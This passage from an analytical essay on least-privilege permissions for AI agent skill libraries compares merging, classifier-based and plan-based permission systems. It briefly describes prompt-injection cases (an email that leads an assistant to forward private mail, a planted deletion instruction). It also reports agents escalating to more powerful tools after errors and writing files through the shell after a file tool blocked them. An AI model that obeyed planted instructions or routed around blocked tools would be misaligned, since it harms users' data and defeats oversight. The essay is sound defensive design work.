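Skills also lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In such cases, the researchers found skills that prescribed one "correct" procedure without stating when it applied or offering a simpler alternative. A merged skill can easily have the same fault if it applies one source skill's heavier procedure to the other's simple tasks. Li and colleagues propose that a skill's frontmatter should state its expected cost, the limits of its use and a lightweight fallback. A skill's author could list its permissions there too.

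### The case for keeping narrow skills

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the main risks for applications built on language models. It attributes the risk to unneeded functions, unneeded permissions and too much freedom to act without approval. In one example, an assistant only has to summarise incoming mail but uses an extension that can also send messages, so a malicious email could trick it into forwarding private mail to an attacker. OWASP's remedies include an extension that can only read mail and a credential with read-only access.

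In terms of the mailbox example, OWASP recommends {M,A} over {M,A,D,S} for summaries. A library owner can't judge a merge only by whether the merged skill is reasonable, because its permissions may all suit a reply and still be excessive for a summary. *SkillScope* gives a similar example, a skill for analysing code repositories.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites evidence against relying on an agent with a broad skill to work out narrower permissions for itself. In one study, coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and included others that it did not. In another, models that delegated work to other agents tended to give them too much access to the workspace. A narrow skill that someone has already checked spares the agent much of the work of choosing permissions, at least for common tasks.

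### How current systems restructure libraries

Several systems from 2026 automatically reorganise skill libraries. They are designed mainly to improve task performance and reduce duplication, so any effect on permissions is incidental.

#### Extracting shared parts

Xiong, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLPYRAMID*, use one model-based agent to find related skills, first by name and description and then by reading them in full. A second agent restructures each group with three rules for overlap:

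- If several skills share a capability, the agent writes it as a new, smaller skill and edits the originals to refer to it.
- If other skills already cover everything in an existing skill, the agent keeps that skill and makes the others refer to it.
- If two of the extracted skills are very similar, the agent merges them.

The first two rules could help with least privilege. "Reply to a message" {M,A,D,S} and "copy a schedule" {M,A,C,E} both read a message and its attachment. Under the first rule, extracting that shared part would create {M,A}, a skill that fits summaries exactly and that the library might have lacked. The second rule would keep {C} as a separate skill nested within {C,E}.

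The system also writes general skills that describe how to combine specific ones. A general "handle scheduling" skill might refer to {M,A}, {D,S} and {C,E}. If the host grants the permissions of all three skills when the agent loads the general one, the agent gets all six permissions at once. If the host grants each smaller skill's permissions only when the agent loads that skill, the general skill provides a plan and no extra access. Xiong and colleagues define a skill by its name, description, content and references, with no field for permissions, so their design leaves this choice open.

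#### Expanding a skill into finer units

*SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) stores skills in four layers. Policies direct a task to a strategy, strategies break down into procedures, and procedures break down into primitives such as single tool calls. When a skill only partly matches a task, a model decides whether to accept it, examine its parts, rewrite it or skip it.

For a question about free time, the model could open "manage calendar", accept "look up events" and skip "change events". A host that granted permissions only for the accepted parts would give the agent {C}. But the system's objective is to maximise task quality minus a penalty for retrieving, checking and using the skills. It opens a skill to remove irrelevant text, and if the whole skill looks relevant, it accepts all of it, including any part that can edit.

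#### Linking and removing duplicates

*SkillOps* records each skill's preconditions, operation, output, a check on the output, and known failures. It calls two skills redundant if their preconditions and outputs are equivalent, without comparing their operations. Two skills that start from a calendar and return a list of free times would therefore count as redundant even if one also deleted declined invitations.

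The released program is more cautious and merges only skills with identical instructions, keeping the one that recent tasks used successfully more often. This could still remove the narrower of two skills. The researchers' test duplicates had changed names, so the comparison must ignore the name, and it may ignore the rest of the frontmatter too. Two copies with the same instructions but different allowed-tools entries could then count as identical. The program would keep the broader copy if it had more successful uses, which may well be the case because it works for more tasks.

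*SkillOps* also links skills that reach the same goal through different operations, so that if one fails, its planner can substitute another. This makes the agent more reliable, but without a permission check, substitution could automate the kind of escalation seen in ToolPrivBench, where models switched to a more powerful tool after an error.

#### Reconciling instructions

The SkillFusion system addresses the conflicts that Huang and colleagues measured. It breaks each skill into separate instructions, records when each one applies, and looks for pairs that conflict or repeat each other. It resolves a direct conflict by adding a condition that determines which instruction applies, or by giving one priority. It replaces competing preferences with a common formulation and removes repetitions. The merged skill keeps the scripts and resources of its sources, so it can do whatever any of them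 could do.

Applied to the calendar, SkillFusion might produce the instruction "Do not change events when answering a question; follow the editing steps when the user asks for a change." The instruction is sensible, but the agent holds both permissions whether it is answering a question or making a change. Huang and colleagues state that anyone who deploys merged skills should keep independent permission checks.

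#### Measured benefits

The table gives one main result for each system.

| System | Measure | Comparison | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillPyramid, by Xiong and colleagues | Average reward in simulated household, shopping and science tasks | 65.8 with the same skills in a flat library | 73.7 |
| SkillLens, by Yu and colleagues | Household tasks completed | 45.0% | 51.3% |
| *SkillOps* | Household tasks completed by an agent that searches for skills | 38.2% with the original library | 41.1% |
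| SkillFusion, by Huang and colleagues | Spreadsheet tasks completed | About 44% after a model rewrote, criticised and revised the skills | 48.8% |

These gains are real but fairly modest. Xiong and colleagues' headline improvement of 38% is over an agent with no skills. The improvement over the same skills in a flat library is 12%. *SkillOps* completed 79.5% of the household tasks when it also planned the agent's actions. When it only maintained the library for six other agents that did their own planning, it added between 0 and 2.5 points, smaller gains than those in the table.

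Merging can help more as the number of instructions grows. In Huang and colleagues' programming tests with four skills, raising the total number of instructions from 20 to 140 cut success from 70.6% to 27.9% when the agent loaded the skills unmerged. With the merged skill, success fell only from 82.5% to 70.8%.

All of these results measure task performance. None of them would change if a merge gave the agent a permission it never used.

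### How a merge can remove the narrow choice

Other systems have simpler criteria for merging. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a program converts each new skill to an embedding and merges it with its nearest neighbour if their similarity is at least 0.8. *CODESKILL* (2026) scores a merge partly on whether the two skills share at least 30% of their rules and whether keeping both would cause duplicate search results, conflict or noise.

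*SkillEarth* (2026) comes closest to protecting permissions. Its merge prompt forbids the model to add, remove or rename tools, so a merge can't introduce a tool that neither source had. But the merged skill has the tools of both sources, and the narrower source is no longer available.

None of these criteria compares what the two skills permit. Suppose a library contains "Summarise attachments" {M,A} and "Handle email" {M,A,D,S}, and a program merges similar skills as follows.

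1. It compares the descriptions. Both concern reading messages and attachments, so they score above the threshold.
2. A model writes a single skill that keeps the tools of both, which are {M,A,D,S}.
3. The program tests the new skill. The agent can still summarise attachments and reply to messages, and it no longer has two similar descriptions to confuse.
4. The program deletes the originals.

Task success stays the same or improves, and the library shrinks. But summarising an attachment now comes with two excess permissions, saving drafts and sending mail. If the assistant summarises 200 attachments a month, it reads 200 files, some perhaps from strangers, while able to send mail.

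A merge can also weaken limits that exist only in a skill's text. In one of Tam and colleagues' cases, two skills for writing graphics-card code required the FP32 number format. In the merged skill, this became "the required PRECISION". The model had followed its merge prompt, which told it to remove problem-specific details such as file paths and to replace repeated fixed values with general parameters. The same prompt could turn "Read only the Projects calendar" into "Read the relevant calendar".

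The merge prompt in *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026), a study of medical agents, carries a similar risk. It keeps everything in a "dominant" skill, adds useful new details from the other skill, and discards whatever contradicts the dominant one. If the dominant skill edits calendars, the other skill's rule against changing events is a contradiction, so a model following the prompt would delete it. SkillFusion preserves instructions more carefully, but in one test its merged skill still covered only 90% of the 60 instructions in its sources. Losing an access restriction could do far more harm than losing a formatting rule.

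Other ways of tidying a library may work better than merging. Tam and colleagues compared three methods on machine-learning and programming tasks. Compared with an unmanaged library, merging improved results by 2.2% on average, turning useful skills into permanent rules by 3.0%, and deleting any skill that had gone unused for five rounds by 4.1%. Each library served a single task that the agent attempted 50 or 100 times, so the ranking may not hold for a library that serves many tasks.

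### A rule for merging

The definitions of sufficiency and excess show when a merge is harmless. If skills s₁ and s₂ become a single skill m that keeps all their tools, then

P(m) = P(s₁) ∪ P(s₂).

Merging s₁ and s₂ gives a task that s₁ fitted exactly every permission in P(s₂) that is not in P(s₁). The reverse holds for a task that s₂ fitted exactly. Both tasks avoid extra permissions only if P(s₁) = P(s₂). If one permission set contains the other, tasks that need the broader skill get no extra permissions, but tasks that need only the narrower one do.

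The rest of the library can make up for the loss. If a merge removes {M,A} but the library also has {M} and {A}, the agent can still combine them into an exact fit for summaries. This gives the following procedure.

1. Determine the grant set of each skill from the permissions that the runtime enforces.
2. If the grant sets are equal, merge or keep the skills on other grounds, such as clarity and performance.
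3. If they differ, replace the two skills with the merged one on paper and repeat Chen and Crampton's test for an exact fit on every known task. If no task loses its exact fit, the merge has no cost in privilege for those tasks.
4. If a task would lose its exact fit, keep the narrow skill unless the person responsible for the agent's access accepts the added excess.

Skills can be merged freely when their grant sets are equal. Otherwise, the narrow skill should be kept unless the added excess is acceptable. This rule is derived from the definitions, not from experiments. It protects only premise 2, so the model may still not select the narrow skill.

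A program could carry out the first three steps without using a model. In Pan and colleagues' SkillGuard system, for example, each skill declares its permissions in a manifest, which the host translates into grants at run time. A merge program should compare those grants rather than skill authors' lists of tools, which are often incomplete.

The designer should measure the excess permissions a merge adds against what the tasks need, not against the previous version of the skill. Suppose a program may add one low-risk permission per merge. It could combine {M} with {M,A}, then with {M,A,D}, then with {M,A,D,S}. Each merge follows the rule, but a task that needs only M ends up with three excess permissions. In one of Tam and colleagues' runs, a single skill did absorb three others in succession.

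#### Same permissions, different instructions

Suppose one skill replies to customer complaints and another replies to job applicants. Both grant {M,A,D,S}, so the rule permits merging them, but a merge may still be a bad idea. The two kinds of reply may need different tones and different legal wording, and a combined document could be long or contradictory. Separate names can also help an auditor, as with the clerk and the loan officer.

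The rule also has a weakness in this case. Suppose the skill for applicants contains the instruction "Write only to addresses on the applicant list". If the host does not enforce this, the two skills have the same grant set, and a merge could delete the instruction without breaking the rule. If the restriction matters, the designer should turn it into a permission before merging, for example by having the host supply the allowed addresses as a parameter. The grant sets then differ, and the rule protects the narrower skill.

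#### A destructive permission that tasks rarely need

Suppose the calendar service has a seventh permission, X, which allows the assistant to permanently delete a whole calendar. The assistant changes events 1,000 times a year but deletes a calendar only twice. Adding X to the editing skill would remove one entry from the catalogue, but the assistant would then be able to delete the user's calendar during each of the 1,000 routine edits.

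This excess is unacceptable because of the damage a single mistake could do. A rule that only counted permissions might still approve it, because each edit gains just one. Step 4 therefore has to consider what the added permission allows and how many tasks would have it, as well as the number of permissions.

The designer could put X in its own skill, {X}, or in a nested skill, {C,E,X}. The disjoint version is better here because a nested skill could also make ordinary edits, so the model might choose it for a vague request such as "Clean up my calendar". With {X} alone, the agent may have to load a second skill to identify the right calendar, but that happens only twice a year. Nesting would be better for a permission that tasks use often and that can do little harm.

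Automatic maintenance could undo this arrangement. Tam and colleagues' deletion rule would soon remove {X}, because the agent would rarely select it. The user would then have to delete calendars by hand, which is inconvenient but safe. Adding X to the editing skill to keep it available would be much worse. The rule can also remove a narrow skill that the agent seldom uses, leaving its tasks to a broader skill. A maintenance program should therefore run the test in step 3 before deleting a skill, not only before merging two.

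#### Sharing text without sharing permissions

Much of the benefit of merging comes from maintaining one set of instructions instead of two, and a designer can often get this benefit without combining the grant sets. For example, "look up events" and "change events" may both need to explain time zones and recurring meetings. The designer can put that explanation in a reference document that both skills point to, much as Xiong and colleagues' system replaces repeated content with a reference. The owner then only has to update the explanation once, and the two skills keep their separate grant sets, {C} and {C,E}.

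## Granting permissions for each task at run time

The strongest objection to dividing a library carefully is that its owner would not have to weigh splits against merges if the runtime could give each task exactly the permissions it needs. The agent could load "manage calendar" {C,E} to answer a question about free time, and the host would withhold E. Premises 2 to 4 would then matter much less, because choosing a broad skill would no longer give the agent extra access.

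Most current software does not work this way. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let a developer choose which tools to expose but do not authorise individual calls by default. By default, then, exposing a tool grants its permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In these agents, each tool does its own checking, so an agent can still write a file through the shell after the file tool has blocked the write. Subagents, which handle part of a task for a main agent, inherit all of its permissions. The objection therefore depends on what runtimes could do, and several research systems have tried granting permissions for each task.

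### Predicting permissions from the task description

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies assign permissions by role only because changing an employee's access for every task would take too much human time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions in milliseconds. In this respect, Noyan writes, an agent is "more governable than a human employee". Noyan had already made a security argument in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*: an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable or deceptive it is.

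In Noyan's design, a task gets a permission only if it passes three checks.

1. A role ceiling lists every permission that the user's department may ever need.
2. A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
3. Prohibition rules break up risky combinations. For example, an agent that can read the database may not also send web requests, unless it works for the data department.

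The classifier runs before the agent starts, so an attacker who hijacks the agent later cannot make it expand its own permissions. An attacker who can alter the task description could still expand them.

Noyan tested the design on 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description was labeled with the minimum permissions the task needed, out of 15. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own machines. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight each method removed, compared with always granting all 15. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9%, the classifier alone 84.2%, and the two together 84.4%.

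Noyan attributes the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% to granting permissions by role. The gap is large, but the comparison is with whole departments, which are much broader than most skills. In the mailbox example, a department's ceiling would be like the single broad skill with all six permissions. The experiment did not include anything like the library {M,A}, {D,S}, {C,E}, which already fits the five original tasks exactly.

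The score also rises when the classifier removes permissions that a task needs, so a classifier that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan acknowledges this and reports how often tasks lost a needed permission. The table includes results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received six examples instead of training. A stricter setting grants a permission only when confidence is higher. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types.

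| Classifier and setting | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision | Average weight of unneeded permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, strictest | 27% | 0.941 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa, recommended | 21% | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, loosest | 16% | 0.832 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku, same as recommended | 14% | 0.865 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku, loosest | 10% | 0.697 | 2.88 |

Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a system should be allowed to block real tasks only if it left fewer than 10% of them without a permission they needed and had a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Adding the role ceilings to the recommended setting raised the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 23%. The ceilings changed what the classifier had granted in only two tasks, and in both they removed something the task needed.

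Noyan attributes the remaining errors to permissions that are too coarse. "Read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive records, and it accounted for 34% of the weight of unneeded permissions. Coarseness explains the excess well, but it explains the missing permissions less well, because those were spread almost evenly over twelve types. The missing permissions also kept the recommended setting below the standard. Splitting "read the database" in two would give the classifier another permission to predict, which it could also get wrong.

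The prohibition rules had no effect on the classifier's grants. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments' ceilings, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair, but the ceiling contained both. A rule against combining permissions therefore works poorly on broad bundles, which is a reason to keep skills narrow even when a runtime enforces such rules.

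All 600 tasks were legitimate, and the same six departments appeared in training and testing. The results could be worse for manipulated descriptions or for a department the classifier had never seen.

### Computing permissions from the agent's plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes permissions after the agent has listed the tool calls it plans to make, rather than predicting them from the request. It works with services that use OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password.

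1. MiniScope reads each service's documentation and records which methods each scope authorises.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. One scope goes below another if the second authorises all of its methods and more.
3. The agent, which starts with no permissions, submits its plan.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises.
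5. If the user has not already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
6. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and checks every call before forwarding it.

In one example, a user asks for a reply to the latest email and grants read access. The email contains the planted instruction "Delete this email after replying", and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope must then request full access to the mailbox, which alerts the user, who refuses. This prevents the deletion, but the task also ends without a reply.

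The solver uses no language model, so a planted instruction can't make it grant more for a given plan. Zhu and colleagues compared it with models that received the same plans and the full table of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. Errors were most common for services with deep hierarchies, such as Google Calendar. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Asking a model for the scopes used about 50,000 extra tokens, or $0.063, for each request that involved several applications.

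The solver's cost measure counts a method twice when two scopes share it. For a task that needs M and C, it gives {M,D} with {C,D} the same cost of 4 as {M,D} with {C,S}, although the second pair grants one more unneeded permission. Counting each method once would fix this, but it would not resolve the incomparable minima that Xu found, where the scope with fewer methods can allow more changes.

A larger limitation is that MiniScope fits permissions to the agent's plan rather than the task. If the agent plans to open the calendar while summarising an attachment, the solver looks for the narrowest scope that allows it to open the calendar. If two tools can do the job and the agent chooses the more powerful one, MiniScope computes the permissions for that tool. Unless the user notices and refuses, the result still depends on premise 4.

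MiniScope also relies on users to judge its requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. One simulated user saw a quarter as many prompts as they would have under a system that asked about each method separately. It is unclear how carefully real users would read these prompts. Tu and Tu report that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, which may mean that most requests were reasonable, that people had stopped reading, or both. Selecting "always allow" turns a grant for one task into standing access, which the solver keeps when it plans later tasks.

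Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver without a task to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. For each connector, they compared the scopes it requested with the narrowest scopes that would support its tools. Six connectors requested broader access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested access to 12 methods when 5 would have been enough, and its Gmail connector had permission to change and delete mail although its tools could only read it. A library's owner could run the same check on every skill before publishing it.

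### Finding excess inside a skill

*SkillScope* looks at individual actions within a skill. Its main example is a "repo-assistant" skill that analyses code repositories. One user asks it to include details of the host computer in its analysis and send the report to a configured address. Another asks only for a local summary of risky recent commits. The skill can handle both requests, but for the second it also collects local environment files that may contain secret keys, reads traces of recent commands and sends the report out. Those actions are appropriate for the first request but go beyond what the second requires.

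SkillScope finds and limits such actions in six steps.

1. It turns the skill's instructions and scripts into a graph of actions, with links that show order, conditions and the flow of data.
2. A model marks the actions that seem to go beyond the skill's stated purpose, or whose need depends on the task.
3. For each marked action, a model writes user requests that should lead the agent to it, along with any test files they require.
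4. The agent carries out each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed or disabled.
5. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it. SkillScope counts the action as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or the task did not need it.
6. SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when the user's request calls for it.

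The comparison in step 4 resembles PRISM's removal tests, but it covers one action in one task instead of a tool across a class of tasks. With this comparison, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 skills with excess actions in a set of 200 human-labelled skills, and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. When a model judged necessity without the two runs, it found 82 and wrongly flagged 25.

SkillScope confirmed excess actions in 6,590 of 68,312 marketplace skills, or about 10%. These actions came from written instructions far more often than from scripts (5,541 skills versus 1,498, with some skills in both groups). Excess actions occurred in 42% of the requests SkillScope generated, but those requests were designed to reach suspicious actions, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

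Rewriting the skills reduced excess actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every task in the test. The whole process used about 46,700 tokens per skill. A marketplace would run it once for each version of a skill, not each time someone used the skill.

These results give little support to the claim that dividing skills is unnecessary. SkillScope makes its changes before the skill runs, and the new condition is a sentence in SKILL.md that works only if the model follows it. FORTIS showed that models often exceed limits written in a skill. When an excess action is embedded in a script, SkillScope also divides the skill by breaking the script into separate units for different tasks. The owner could go further and publish "summarise commits locally" as a skill with no network access, a limit that a host could enforce.

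### How well models predict permissions

Any system that grants permissions by task needs a person or program to predict which permissions each task will need. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks. A model reads the task, looks at the environment and writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions, and programs checked whether the agent could complete the task under the policy and whether an attack would succeed.

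Leading models often wrote policies that left out files the task needed and also included unused or sensitive ones. Making a model more cautious would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. Giving models more time to reason did not help either. Each became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, granting either too much or too little.

Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model work in two separate steps. It first imagined carrying out the task and listed everything it might need, then reviewed each entry and removed whatever it could not justify. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and reduced the number of successful attacks on every model tested.

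Predictions also have to be made early to be safe. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose host sets the maximum permissions for a task before the agent has seen any repository text or tool output, so an attacker who plants instructions in the repository can't influence that limit. However, the host has to predict which files the task will involve without having read any of them.

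Vague requests cause the same problem here as when models choose skills. A system that grants permissions for "Sort out my Friday" has to decide whether to include E. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can be unclear how to divide a request into precise permissions, and that a manipulated request may include more than the user intended.

Checking each action as it happens avoids some of this guesswork, but the check can be wrong too. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews potentially dangerous tool calls. In real use, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions and missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped.

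*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and found that they did better when the request stated its scope explicitly. Eight statements, written before the researchers saw any results, settled whether the agent was allowed to touch the target in all 389 combinations of request and target. A skill could supply similar statements for the tasks it covers, so users would not have to write them.

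### Permissions for subagents

A main agent that delegates work has to decide what each subagent may access. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this decision in 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The main agent could not read images or audio and could access only some of the files, so it had to create subagents and give each one a list of tools and folders. Every model managed the same kinds of subagent, which makes the results easier to compare.

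For 11 of the 12 models, subagents used 67% to 80% of the kinds of tool they received but opened only 37% to 49% of their files. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of files opened, at 49.2%. The twelfth model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did far worse on both measures. When a subagent only needed to read, models rarely gave it tools that could make changes, so they could follow a simple rule about privilege. The extra files and tools did not lead to more completed tasks.

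These figures compare what subagents received with what they used, which may differ from what they needed. If a subagent opens a file unrelated to its job, the score goes up. A main agent may also have a good reason to share a whole folder when it doesn't know which file contains the answer. Still, in most cases subagents left more than half of the files unopened, which is hard to explain by necessary searching alone.

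### The cost of permissions that are too tight

An agent with too few permissions doesn't always stop and ask. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents on command-line tasks while the operating system restricted their access to the network, files or administrative rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. Success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by up to 167.3%. Some agents kept trying until they ran out of time, and others produced wrong solutions.

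The restrictions were general company policies, not permissions chosen for each task, so a well-fitted grant should hinder the agent less. But the results suggest what could happen in the roughly one in five tasks where Noyan's classifier leaves out a permission. An agent would probably do better if it knew its limits in advance. It can learn them from a skill that includes the line "This skill cannot change events", but if the runtime silently withholds E, the agent has to work this out from errors.

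*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents respect who is authorised to do what, supports letting the runtime enforce any refusal that a program can check. Models would still need better training to stop failing on authorised requests.

### Learning permissions from skills

*From Procedures to Permissions* uses skills to teach models which permissions to grant. A skill describes the work step by step, so it is better evidence of what each step requires than a record of the files a subagent opened.

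For each skill, a model invents a task, creates the files for it and writes a detailed procedure that lists the tools and files for every step. A second run carries out the task with subagents, using the procedure to decide what each may access. Another model then checks the result without seeing the procedure. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed. The researchers removed the procedures from these runs and used them to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so it had to work out permissions from the task itself.

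The table shows results on ClawArena-Team. The two middle rows are versions of the training that left out one part.

| Version of the model | Granted tools used | Granted files used | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Trained without written procedures | 63.6% | 38.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without checking the runs | 57.7% | 30.5% | 49.2% |
| Full method | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |

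The model became more precise and also completed more tasks. Its file precision is higher than any of the 12 models achieved in Xiong, Ji and colleagues' test, although Claude Fable 5 completed many more of the tasks (74.4%). File precision rose by 24.1 points with the written procedures but by only 2.9 without them, so most of that gain depended on stating what each step needed.

In one scenario, the agent had to judge whether satellite images supported a reported change to a boundary. The untrained model gave the subagent checking the legal definition access to the whole documents folder and three tools. After training, the model gave that subagent only one PDF and the file-reading tool. The trained model also limited access for the image and survey work, and completed all five parts of the scenario, up from four.

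The method is limited by the quality of the skills it learns from. If "repo-assistant" tells the agent to collect environment files for every analysis, a procedure based on it might well require those files. Removing excess from skills first, with something like SkillScope, should give the model better examples, though nobody has tested the two methods together.

### When the service offers nothing narrower

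A runtime that only selects scopes can't grant less than the service's smallest scope. In an example from Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, OAuth can give an agent permission to make bank transfers, but the task may be only to send $100 to Bob. Their paper, *PAuth*, proposes that giving an agent a task should authorise only the specific operations the task implies.

Without such a service, the runtime can check the details of each call, such as the recipient and the amount, and refuse anything that doesn't match. This limits the agent more tightly than dividing skills could on its own. Zhu and colleagues considered adding similar checks to MiniScope, for example to limit Slack messages to one recipient, but made them optional because users might tire of approving so many details.

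### What is left for the library to do

If the runtime had good checks on individual calls, the library would not need separate skills for every account, recipient or folder, because the host could set those limits for each task. The library would still need to separate kinds of work that require different permissions, such as reading a calendar and changing it.

A well-divided library would give the runtime a reviewed default. Suppose a classifier predicts {M,A,S} for a reply to a message, but the agent must save a draft first, which also requires D. If the host grants only the predicted permissions, the task fails. If it instead grants the smallest combination of skills that covers the prediction, it loads {M,A} and {D,S}, which includes D. The three-skill library has only seven possible combinations, so a reviewer can check them all in advance. This approach could add an unneeded permission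 when a task is unusual, and no experiment has measured how often it would help. With a single broad skill, however, the only safe default would be all six permissions.

Skills are also a convenient unit for asking for a user's consent. Most people can answer "Allow the assistant to read your calendar?" but would struggle to judge a list of Google scopes. MiniScope shows users the service's own description of each scope, which is only as clear as the service made it. A skill can describe the access by the task it is used for. That only helps if the skill is narrow, because a person who agrees to "manage calendar" to find a free hour has also agreed to let the agent change events.

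Finally, skills can record what each step needs. The training results suggest that this information is more useful than examples of finished tasks, at least for deciding which files to share. The record is easier to write and test when a skill does only one kind of work. If one skill covers both local summaries and external reports, its list of permissions has to cover both, and the runtime must work out which ones the current task needs before it can grant fewer.
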